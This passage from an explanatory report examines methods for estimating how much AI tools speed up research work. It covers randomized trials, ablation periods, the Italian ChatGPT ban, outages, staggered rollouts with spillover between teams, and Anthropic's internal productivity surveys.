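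That calculation shows that moderate selection would not turn a 6% speed-up into a doubling, but it can't rule out a much larger effect. Cutting 20 hours to two, as in the developer's example, is a 90% reduction, and the developers who held back such tasks did so because they expected savings of that size. The trial did not test those expectations, which may be wrong, as they were in early 2025.

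### Trials closer to AI research

METR listed several ways to fix the design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would give developers less room to pick tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and effects would be harder to detect. METR could also give everyone a fixed task, as in the Copilot trial. METR's 2026 *Notes* include work that needs no trial, such as analyses of coding transcripts and of public records of discoveries.

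METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, used a fixed task much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in open-source software. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

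This design removes both kinds of selection that spoiled the previous trial. Participants can't withhold a task that METR chose, and nobody has a reason to refuse, because everyone gets a capable AI. But because no group worked without AI, the 1.8 figure measures only the gain over the older model. The task also has a clear score, which an AI system can use to test many changes. Deciding which experiment to run next, or what a puzzling result means, offers no such feedback, so the figure may not apply to those parts of research.

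A trial inside an AI company would face further problems. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance, in fields from biosecurity to law. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns, so companies may have run trials that outsiders don't know about.

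One difficulty with the comparison group is that any measured effect is "always relative to something", as one of the experts put it, since programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot. METR's first trial barred generative AI tools from the comparison tasks but permitted search engines, some of which use AI. At a laboratory where AI already writes much of the code, an engineer working by hand would still build on that code and get help from colleagues who use AI. The trial would then measure a smaller effect than the full difference between having AI and never having had it.

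Participants assigned to work without AI can also cheat, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the control group usually can't obtain the drug. Paskov and colleagues report remedies such as restricting laptops, blocking websites and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI, so that the researchers can exclude their data.

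Companies also update their models, sometimes without notice. If everyone in a trial gets the update at once, the comparison stays fair, but it measures the average effect of a changing tool rather than of one model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version. An AI company could easily do this for its own staff, but they would have to use an older model until the trial ended.

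Finally, people know whether they are using AI, so researchers cannot use a placebo to hide the treatment. The participants in METR's first trial expected AI to help and reported their own working times. Any resulting bias would probably have favoured AI, so it is unlikely to explain the slowdown, but it could account for part of the speed-up measured in other trials.

### Beyond the single task

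AI changes which work is worth doing. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Similarly, a check on an experiment might take 16 hours by hand but be worth only four hours of the researcher's time. The researcher would skip it without AI, but if AI cuts the time to one hour, running the check brings a net gain worth three hours.

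A trial based on the tasks researchers did before AI would leave out the check and miss this gain. In a trial based on their current tasks, the check would count as a 16-fold speed-up, which greatly exaggerates the gain. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) therefore separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially. A trial that fixes its tasks in advance can measure either of the first two, depending on where the tasks come from, but to measure value, someone would have to judge what each result was worth.

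Running agents in parallel causes a different error. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand, and an agent also takes two hours but needs only 40 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that measures time from start to finish would find that AI has no effect, yet a developer who runs three agents at once completes three tasks, rather than one, in two hours. Counting only the developer's active time, as METR did in its pilot, would capture this threefold gain if people could log their minutes accurately, but it would leave out the cost of the agents' computing power.

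Other people also have to review code. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent revising their work after a colleague had reviewed it, but not the colleague's time. One developer's extra submissions barely lengthen a review queue, but the queue grows if everyone submits more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used data from 718 firms, found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and software output rose by less than coding productivity. Using a task-level trial to estimate AI's contribution would count the full gain in coding speed rather than the smaller gain in output.

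Engineers share a limited supply of chips for experiments. One engineer who prepares experiments twice as fast may find free chips to run them on, but if all the engineers speed up this much, many experiments will have to wait. A task-level trial therefore gives at most a labour multiplier for the kind of work it includes, and how much that multiplier speeds up research progress still depends on a production function.

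Suppose the 18% saving among METR's returning developers applied to the invented team of ten, whose members spent 20 of their 40 weekly hours on code. Each would save 3.6 hours a week, a serial labour acceleration of about 1.1. With Greenblatt's central constants, overall AI progress would be only 3% to 4% faster. Testing such a conversion by experiment would require whole teams to work without AI long enough for their plans, review queues and use of chips to adjust.

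## Periods without AI tools, planned and accidental

A laboratory could run this experiment by having some of its teams work without some or all of their AI tools for several weeks and measuring their output. This is called an ablation period.

The laboratory has to choose which tools to withdraw. Besides coding assistants, laboratories use models to generate training data and grade other models' answers, and some training methods might not work without these models. Withdrawing only the assistants measures how much AI helps the staff, while withdrawing everything could stop the research. Leaving the chips that ran the assistants idle would give the gross effect of AI, and letting the team use them for experiments would give the effect net of the computing power the assistants use.

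Comparing a month without AI to the month before would bring back confounding. A crossover design avoids this by having teams take turns. Suppose AI makes two teams 1.5 times as productive, and new chips make everyone 1.2 times as productive from the second month on:

| Team | Output in month 1 | Output in month 2 | With AI divided by without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (no AI) | 180 (AI) | 1.8 |
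| B | 150 (AI) | 120 (no AI) | 1.25 |

Team A's ratio is too high and team B's is too low. If we multiply the two ratios and take the square root, the contribution of the chips cancels out and the result is 1.5. Differences in skill between the teams cancel out too, as they do when researchers randomize tasks.

Crossover trials usually include a washout, a gap between the two halves that does not count towards the result. In a drug trial, it gives the first drug time to leave the body. In a laboratory, it would give people time to get used to writing code by hand again, but code AI had already written would stay in the repository. If that code raised team B's second month from 120 to 135, the estimate would fall from 1.5 to 1.41.

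The best measure of output would closely reflect research progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how much less computing power they need each year to reach a given level of performance. One team's gains on that measure would be small and erratic over a single month, so a short trial would probably have to count completed experiments instead and have reviewers judge their value without knowing which month they came from.

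METR (2026) wrote in a July note on the relative cost-effectiveness of people and AI agents that comparing people with and without AI would be very informative but difficult to organize. Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on research tasks. They rate these trials as moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive. Neither suggests having a laboratory's own teams do their regular work without AI for weeks. No AI company appears to have published results from such an ablation period, although some may have run one privately.

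### If AI vanished, and if it had never come

A period without AI tools can overstate how much AI has sped up a team, because the team has adapted to having them. Imagine a team that completes 15 experiments a month with AI. If AI had never been available, the team would have hired another engineer, kept up its coding skills and understood its own code, and it would complete 10. If the team lost AI today, it would be out of practice, short an engineer and responsible for thousands of lines of code that nobody had read, and it might complete only 7. Measuring the team during such a period would give a speedup of 2.1 times (15 divided by 7), although AI has made the team only 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

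Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses a baseline without significant AI contributions, which is closer to a world that never had AI. The figure of 7 is more useful to a company that wants to know how much an outage would hurt it.

Anthropic provided some evidence on loss of practice with a randomized trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the trial had 52 participants, and those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who did not. The AI users finished only marginally faster. The trial tested learning a new skill rather than losing an old one, but after a year of such work a team would know much less about its own tools than a team that had never used AI.

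*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users of chatbots in South Korea, most of them students, worked without them for four days and kept diaries. All ten said that using chatbots had held back their skills, and a junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. The study did not measure output, so the diaries can show how people react to losing access but not how much less they produce.

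Some of those reactions would distort an ablation period. One participant put tasks off until the study was over. If team A moved 10 units of work from its month without AI to the next month, its output would fall from 100 to 90 in the first month and rise from 180 to 190 in the second. The ratio would rise from 1.8 to 2.1, overstating AI's value. But if the team replaced the postponed work with work for which AI is little help, its output would hardly fall, and the trial would understate AI's value. Fixing the list of projects in advance would limit both errors.

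Other participants accepted lower quality, and one considered working overtime. If the trial counts only finished tasks per week, both reactions make AI look less useful than it is. Selection is also a problem, as it was when METR's developers refused to work without AI. One participant said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

People working without AI would still build on what it had already produced, as they do in a task-level trial. They may also keep what they learned from AI, as support staff at one firm did during outages of their AI assistant. METR also points out that if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they will achieve less on a program that other agents have already optimized. Withdrawing agents then would slow progress only a little, because they have already made the improvements they are good at.

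These benefits can outweigh the loss of practice if the period lasts long enough. After half a year, the hypothetical team might have relearned its skills and hired an engineer while still using everything AI had built. If it then completed 12 experiments a month, the measured acceleration would be 1.25, below the true 1.5. The result of an ablation period therefore depends on its length, and no length is sure to show how the team would have worked if it had never had AI.

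### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists used the ban to study software developers with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in Italy with the change in countries that had no ban. If output fell by 5% in Italy and rose by 1% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of about 6%. All the studies below used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

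*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger analysis that replaced the 2023 paper, found no significant overall effect on output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers through the whole ban and found a modest fall in output.

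| Study | Developers | Period | Measure | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 | Two workdays before, two after | Chance of releasing software on a given day | About −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Four workdays before, four after | Chance of any output on a given day | +3%, not significant |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | New projects, code changes and submissions combined | −6.4% |

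The 50% figure is weak evidence. It applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day, 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Releases were the study's preferred measure, but this is the only significant result among the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in its main table. With 16 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce 0.8 significant results on average.

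In the 2024 analysis, the margin of error for overall output runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. Without ChatGPT, developers closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but those with newer accounts became slightly more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been wasting inexperienced users' time with wrong answers or distracting them.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with ChatGPT raising productivity most among novices. They argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. This is plausible, but the studies also used different measures and comparison countries, so the length of the period may not explain the whole disagreement. Over their longer window, they found that developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the ban, and that reviews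 and discussions of other people's code rose by 9.6% once ChatGPT returned. A four-day comparison could easily miss such slow effects on learning and collaboration.

The ban only partly cut off access to AI tools. GitHub Copilot stayed available, and Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can get around such blocks, jumped in the days after the ban. Many developers may not have been using ChatGPT anyway. If only a fifth of them used it and the ban stopped them all, an average fall of 6.4% across all developers would mean an average fall of 32% among users. The estimates therefore cover the loss of one early chatbot by developers in one country, and are a poor guide to what an AI company would lose today without its coding agents.

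### Outages

Unplanned outages create many short periods without AI tools instead of a single long one. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study investors. For each stock, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This controls for fixed differences between companies and for the usual patterns within a trading day. A laboratory could make the same comparison with its logs of code changes and experiments.

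The method suits share trading better than research, because an investor who can't trade for an hour may miss an opportunity, while a researcher can often do the task later. An engineer who goes to lunch while the assistant is down produces nothing in that hour but may still finish the day's work. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim about an outage on February 24, 2026. The founder offered no measurements. Even if the 90% figure were accurate for that hour, it would not show that AI makes developers ten times as productive.

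Outages also don't happen at random. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models. People may be working unusually hard at those times, in which case comparing their output during an outage with that of an ordinary day would understate the harm. There seem to be no published measurements yet of developers' output during outages of coding tools, only anecdotes.

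### The pauses of 2026

After a 2026 security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for deployment. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research", since some work resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused.

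If OpenAI's models improved more slowly during those weeks, the slowdown would be almost no evidence of how much AI assistance contributes to progress. The company had stopped part of the training that improves the models, so progress would have slowed even if its coding assistants were useless. Staff who normally ran that training may also have moved to security work, and other teams may have benefited from the freed chips.

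A training pause that also barred staff from using the newest models as agents would be closer to an ablation period. It would still combine the effects of losing AI assistance and losing training runs, unless some teams lost only the assistance and continued the same work on the same chips. OpenAI could check its internal records for such teams, but outsiders can't separate the two effects using only the dates of a pause and the next model's scores.

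When a company suspends a newly launched model for its customers, its own researchers may well keep access. If they do, their pace during the suspension can't be used to measure how much the model helps them. A change in pace among customers who go back to the previous model could indicate how much the new one had helped, but few customers would have reorganized their work around it if the suspension came within days of the launch.

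### What weeks without AI would cost

A planned experiment need not slow research much if only some of the staff give up AI tools. If AI makes teams 1.5 times as productive, a team without it loses a third of its output, or about ten days' work over a month. If a tenth of a laboratory's researchers did this for a month, the laboratory would lose roughly one day of overall progress. Even if AI made them four times as productive, it would lose just over two days. These figures leave out staff frustration and missed deadlines, which may be why managers would refuse.

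A crossover experiment makes sense only for a company with many comparable teams, because with few teams the estimate is imprecise. Suppose a team's monthly output varies by about 30% for reasons unrelated to AI. If eight teams took part and the central estimate were a 1.5-fold gain, the margin of error would run from about 1.0 to 2.2. With 32 teams, it would narrow to between 1.3 and 1.75. Eight teams would be enough to rule out a fourfold gain, but hardly enough to distinguish a large benefit from none.

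An ablation period would also come too late to inform the decision to deploy a model. Drawing on a randomized trial in biology, METR (2026) observes that rigorous trials can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. An ablation period could still inform a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns the pace of progress over several model generations.

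Less disruptive versions provide less information. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes timing people as they work with the latest AI and estimating how long the same tasks would take without it. Nobody has to stop using AI, but the time without it is again a guess. A weekly day without AI would also cause little disruption, but staff could postpone the tasks that suit AI until the next morning.

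A laboratory could also withdraw only its newest model. Staff would lose less, so they would have less reason to refuse, and they would need little time to adjust. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard's aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, not to measure it, and rivals' access to the model would complicate comparisons between companies.

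Like METR's pilot with Fable 5, this experiment would measure only the gain over an older model, but repeating it with each release would allow a longer comparison. If three successive models each made teams 1.2 times as productive as the model before, their combined effect would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. An uncertainty of 10% in each step would grow to about 17% over all three. The combined figure would also leave out the help that staff already got from the model the laboratory was using at the time of the first experiment.

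## Staggered rollouts and spillover between teams

A company can also compare teams while it is still handing out a tool, so nobody has to give it up. Licences and training places are often scarce, so some teams get access weeks or months before others. In this staggered rollout, the pace of the teams still waiting indicates how fast the others would have worked without the tool, provided that the tool doesn't affect the waiting teams.

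### Four numbers and one assumption

Economists usually analyse rollouts with difference-in-differences, the method they applied to Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In its simplest form it needs four numbers. Suppose one team gets AI between two quarters and another keeps waiting, while new chips help both:

| | Experiments before | Experiments after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with AI | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
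| Waiting team | 80 | 96 | 1.2 |

The waiting team's output grew by a factor of 1.2. If the first team's output would have grown by the same factor without AI, that team would have completed 120 experiments instead of 150, so AI made it 1.25 times as productive. Comparing the two teams only afterwards gives 1.56, which includes the lead the first team already had, and comparing the first team only with its own past gives 1.5, which includes the effect of the new chips.

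The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both teams would have followed the same trend without AI. The analyst has to decide whether that means the chips would have increased each team's experiments by the same percentage or by the same number. If it is the same number, the first team would have reached 116 without AI, and AI's factor rises to 1.29.

Past data can make the parallel trends assumption more believable but cannot prove it. If teams' output has moved together for a year, it will probably continue to do so. But the assumption fails if managers give AI first to teams whose projects are about to become more productive. It also fails if waiting teams postpone work until they get access, which lowers their output and inflates AI's apparent effect. Randomising the order of access stops managers from favouring certain teams, but waiting teams may still postpone work.

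Some company studies have no group waiting for access and instead compare heavy users with light ones. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that output rose by 61.3% among heavy users of a firm's AI tools and fell by 11.4% among light users, and calls the gap of 72.7 percentage points a "robust treatment effect". But engineers who start a demanding coding project will both use the tools more and produce more code, while those who move into planning or management will do less of both, so there would be a gap even if the tools had no effect.

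### When the effect grows over time

With many teams, each start date provides a new set of four numbers. Economists long combined these sets in a two-way fixed-effects regression, which estimates a baseline for each team, a monthly shift common to all teams, and a single effect of AI. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that this works if the effect stays constant over time, even if it differs between teams. But people get better at using AI tools, and the tools improve, so the effect probably grows.

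Imagine two teams that would each produce 100 units a month without AI. AI adds 10 units in a team's first month with it and 30 in its second:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 110 (AI) | 130 (AI) |
| Team B | 100 | 100 | 110 (AI) |

In month 2, the regression compares team A with team B, which doesn't have AI yet, and estimates a gain of 10. In month 3, it compares team B, which has just received AI, with team A, which already had it. Team B's output rises by 10 and team A's by 20, so AI appears to have reduced team B's output by 10. The regression averages the two comparisons and estimates that AI had no effect, although it helped both teams in every month they had it.

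Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of such two-group comparisons, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. The problem is that some of these comparisons use teams that already have the tool as the comparison group. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, from *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), instead estimates a separate effect in each month for each group of teams that started using the tool at the same time. The analyst then averages these effects, for example by how long teams have had the tool.

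Using only waiting teams as the comparison gives the correct gain of 10 for team A in month 2, but no estimate for month 3, when no teams are still waiting. To measure AI's effect on a team after six months, a company therefore has to keep some other teams waiting for those six months.

### Rollouts of early assistants

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT, that suggested replies. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. To avoid making customers wait, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions, so teammates got access at different times.

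Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more chats per hour. Without adjustment for differences between individuals, the estimate was 24%, partly because the workers who received AI were already faster. Newer methods that avoid comparisons with existing users mostly gave estimates above 15%, as expected from the example of the two teams. Because the least skilled fifth of workers gained 36% and the most skilled fifth gained nothing, we can infer little from the average about specialists at an AI laboratory.

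The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month handled chats about as slowly as before they had it. Those who had used it for three months were still faster than before they had it. Workers who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement, so the others had probably learned from the suggestions. The estimates are noisy, and chats during outages may have been different from other chats. Comparing outages with normal hours would leave out whatever workers had learned, while the estimate from the rollout includes it in AI's effect.

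Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments in which three companies randomized which developers got access to GitHub Copilot or when they got it. They counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review. Many developers with access never used Copilot, so the analysis estimates the effect on users by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between developers with and without access.

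| Company | Developers | Who got access | Effect on users' pull requests (standard error) | Estimate that ignores the randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | A random half, from September 2022 | +27% (13) | +8% |
| Accenture | 320 | A random 61%, from July 2023 | +18% (19) | +53% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Everyone, in random order over about six weeks in autumn 2023 | +54% (43) | +2% |

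Combining the three results gives an increase of 26%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The staggered rollout at the manufacturer contributed little to this estimate despite having the most developers. Its margin of error runs from −30% to +138%, because teams differed in access for only a few weeks and developers' output varies greatly from week to week. Slow uptake weakened the Microsoft experiment too. Only 8.5% of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised the figure to 42.5%, but soon afterward the company ended the experiment early because developers without access were asking for Copilot.

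The last column of the table compares developers by when they actually started using Copilot, as an analyst of an ordinary rollout would have to do. This gave a lower estimate than the randomized comparison at two companies and a higher one at the third. Chance may explain some of the difference, but one cannot assume that self-selection always inflates the estimated benefit of AI.

### Rollouts of coding agents

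Those assistants suggested chat replies or completed lines of code. Microsoft's rollout in early 2026 involved Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, agents that developers run from the command line. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. They used data from the previous 15 months to fit the relationship between this group's output and that of engineers who never adopted the agents. From that relationship and the non-adopters' later output, they predicted how many pull requests the adopters would have completed without the agents.

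The adopters completed 24% more than predicted over the next four months, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The comparison engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had begun in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the prediction had worked well before the rollout. But engineers chose whether to adopt, and the check cannot detect cases where a busy project led someone both to try an agent and to submit more code that January.

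Larger increases appear in public code, but they are smaller for finished software than for individual code changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched AI users with similar developers among more than 100,000 people on GitHub. With autonomous agents, the cumulative gain from AI reached 180% for commits (saved code changes), 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The paper attributes the difference to human bottlenecks and estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more AI can do little to replace scarce human work. A rollout study that counts commits would therefore measure six times the gain of one that counts releases, even if both compared the right developers.

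Comparison groups without AI are also getting harder to find. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, warns that projects in its comparison group may have used other AI tools, possibly without leaving visible traces.

### Why a laboratory is a hard setting

None of these studies covers research teams at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The study of Microsoft's 2026 rollout comes closest, but it measured software engineering at a company with tens of thousands of engineers working on many separate products. The support workers in the earlier rollout worked individually, and the quality of one person's work did not directly affect anyone else's.

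Teams at an AI laboratory share code, internal tools, reviewers, a queue for chips and the results of experiments. Through any of these, one team's use of AI can affect teams that do not have it, which is called spillover. A team with AI might write a faster training program that everyone then uses, or discover that a promising method fails and save others from trying it. The same team might also lengthen the queues for review and chips.

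The extra reviewing can fall on the most experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after Copilot's preview release in 2021. Less experienced contributors produced more code, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Today's agents are far stronger than Copilot was in 2021, and they could either speed up reviews or create many more of them.

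AI use itself can also spread. At Microsoft, when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used Copilot CLI, a colleague's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because engineers in the same part of a company are alike. But if colleagues do persuade each other to use AI, people on a team still waiting for access will try to get it early, or will ask a friend who has it to run something for them.

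Suppose AI makes treated teams 1.4 times as productive as they were when nobody had it, and half of a laboratory's teams are still waiting:

| Effect on waiting teams | Treated teams | Waiting teams | Measured ratio | Average across the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Shared code helps them by 15% | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Clogged review slows them by 10% | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.15 |

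Comparing teams that have AI with teams still waiting for it understates AI's benefit when spillover helps the waiting teams and overstates it when spillover harms them. The measured ratio can even rank two laboratories in the wrong order. The laboratory with the review backlog has the higher ratio, 1.56, but its overall output has risen by only 15%, compared with 28% at the laboratory with shared code.

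Choosing the order of access at random does not solve this, because the groups can still affect each other afterwards.

### Measuring the spillover

To deal with spillover, a laboratory could group teams that share code and reviewers into clusters, then randomly choose which clusters get AI. Most of the spillover would then stay among teams with the same access, and the comparison between clusters would include it.

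A saturation design goes further by varying the share of teams in each cluster that get AI. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes it as lying between treating whole clusters and treating the same proportion of every cluster. An invented result might look like this, with 100 as the output of a team in a cluster without AI:

| Share of the cluster's teams with AI | Output of teams with AI | Output of waiting teams |
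|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Half | 140 | 115 |
| All | 150 | – |

In the half-treated clusters, teams still waiting for AI produce 15% more than teams in clusters without AI, and this difference is the spillover. Comparing teams with AI to waiting teams within the half-treated clusters gives a factor of only 1.22. Giving AI to everyone multiplies output by 1.5, because teams with AI also benefit from each other's work. The factor of 1.5 is the relevant one for counterfactual attribution at a laboratory where everyone uses AI.

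Hudgens and Halloran worked out how to separate such effects in vaccine trials, where vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours. Baird and colleagues later studied how best to choose the share to treat in each cluster. Both approaches need clusters that do not affect each other, which may be true of distant villages, but clusters in a laboratory compete for the same chips. If AI lengthens the queue for chips so much that every cluster's output falls by 10%, the loss cancels out when clusters are compared. The comparison would still give a factor of 1.5, although the laboratory's total output had risen by a factor of only 1.35.

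Giving each cluster a fixed allowance of chips during the experiment would prevent this. It would also stop teams with AI from using chips that waiting teams leave idle, so the result might understate what AI achieves under the laboratory's normal rules.

Exposure mapping estimates spillover without separate clusters. The analyst scores every team on its contact with AI, measured, for example, by the share of the code it builds on that came from treated teams, or the share of its reviewers who also review for treated teams. The analyst then compares high-scoring and low-scoring teams among those still waiting for AI. A team whose code connects to everyone else's will usually score high and may be unusual in other ways, so a fair comparison uses teams that had the same chance of each score when the laboratory drew lots.

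A laboratory's code and review records would supply most of the scores, but those records would miss ideas that people exchange over lunch. If the scores leave out an important route for spillover, the estimate will be wrong. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) develops designs for general networks and reports that they have greater statistical power than saturation designs when spillover crosses cluster boundaries or reaches only part of a cluster.

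### Few teams and frequent releases

These remedies need many clusters, and a laboratory has few. Suppose its teams form 16 clusters, and each cluster's output typically changes by about 30% between periods for reasons unrelated to AI. If eight clusters receive AI and the central estimate is that AI multiplies output by 1.4, the range of uncertainty is about 1.0 to 1.9. If the teams work together so closely that they form only four clusters, the range is about 0.4 to 5. Hiring more people into the same clusters would hardly help, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of clusters.

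Measuring spillover divides the data further. If the laboratory tried four different shares of treated teams, with four clusters at each share, an estimated spillover of 1.15 would have an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 1.9, so the laboratory could not tell whether AI had helped the waiting teams or slowed them down.

A longer rollout would reduce the noise, but new models arrive too quickly. Teams may need weeks to adopt a tool and more weeks to learn it, as at Microsoft and the customer-support company. If a better model is ready after two months, managers will want everyone to have it, and the comparison will end just as the treated teams are becoming proficient. Giving the new model only to the treated teams would allow the comparison to continue, but the result would mix the effects of two models.

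Frequent releases could help if the laboratory randomly assigned early access each time. Suppose it did this for six releases with the same 16 clusters, and each model made teams 1.2 times as productive as the previous one. Pooling the six rollouts would narrow the uncertainty range to roughly 1.06 to 1.36, if random changes in output were unrelated from one release to the next. The rollouts would also compare each model with the one before it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that earlier field experiments and rollouts only compare having AI with not having it. But a few weeks of early access would mostly show what people can do with a model before they have reorganized their work around it.

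## Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up

A survey is much easier to run than any of these experiments, because nobody has to give up a tool or wait for one. Respondents estimate their own speedup by comparing their recent work with how they imagine it would have gone without AI. Each answer relies on a guess about a counterfactual, often by someone who has not worked without AI for months.

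As in a task-level trial, the comparison probably assumes that colleagues still use AI and that existing AI-written code remains. Even if every answer were accurate, simply averaging the answers would not give the speedup for the whole laboratory.

### Anthropic's three surveys

In November 2025, 18 of Anthropic's technical staff each spent over two hours testing Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks and taking notes, then estimated how much it raised their productivity. Most of them were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model.

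For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, including staff in general research and infrastructure roles because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Respondents' estimates ranged from a 30% improvement to a 700% improvement, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

The third survey, a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across the research teams, produced the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, respondents estimated their output relative to what it would have been without access to any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

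| Survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2x | 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2x | 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130, from research teams | About 4x | Not given |

These results can't show a trend because each survey had different respondents. The median was 2 in both of the first two surveys, but the first surveyed heavy users and the second a broader group, which may have hidden a rise. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay compared the median of 4 for Mythos Preview with the mean of 2.52 for Opus 4.6, and calculated that Mythos Preview raised productivity 59% more. Comparing the two medians gives a doubling.

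In samples this small, one person can change the mean a lot. If only one respondent gave the 700% answer about Opus 4.6, the other 15 averaged about 115% rather than 152%. One extreme answer affects the medians less, but a median describes a typical respondent rather than the laboratory as a whole.

Before the first survey, Anthropic decided that it would rule out Opus 4.5 being able to automate a junior researcher's job only if fewer than half the participants thought it could and the median uplift was below 3x. It set no such limit in advance for the Opus 4.6 survey. By the earlier standard, the March median of 4x would have been too high to rule out this ability.

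Most participants in the first survey said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, the program they used it through. Anthropic concluded that the program contributed more to the uplift than the model did. But participants may have preferred to keep Claude Code only because it was harder to replace. Staff who lost Opus 4.5 could have gone back to the previous model, while losing Claude Code might have meant copying code in and out of a chat window.

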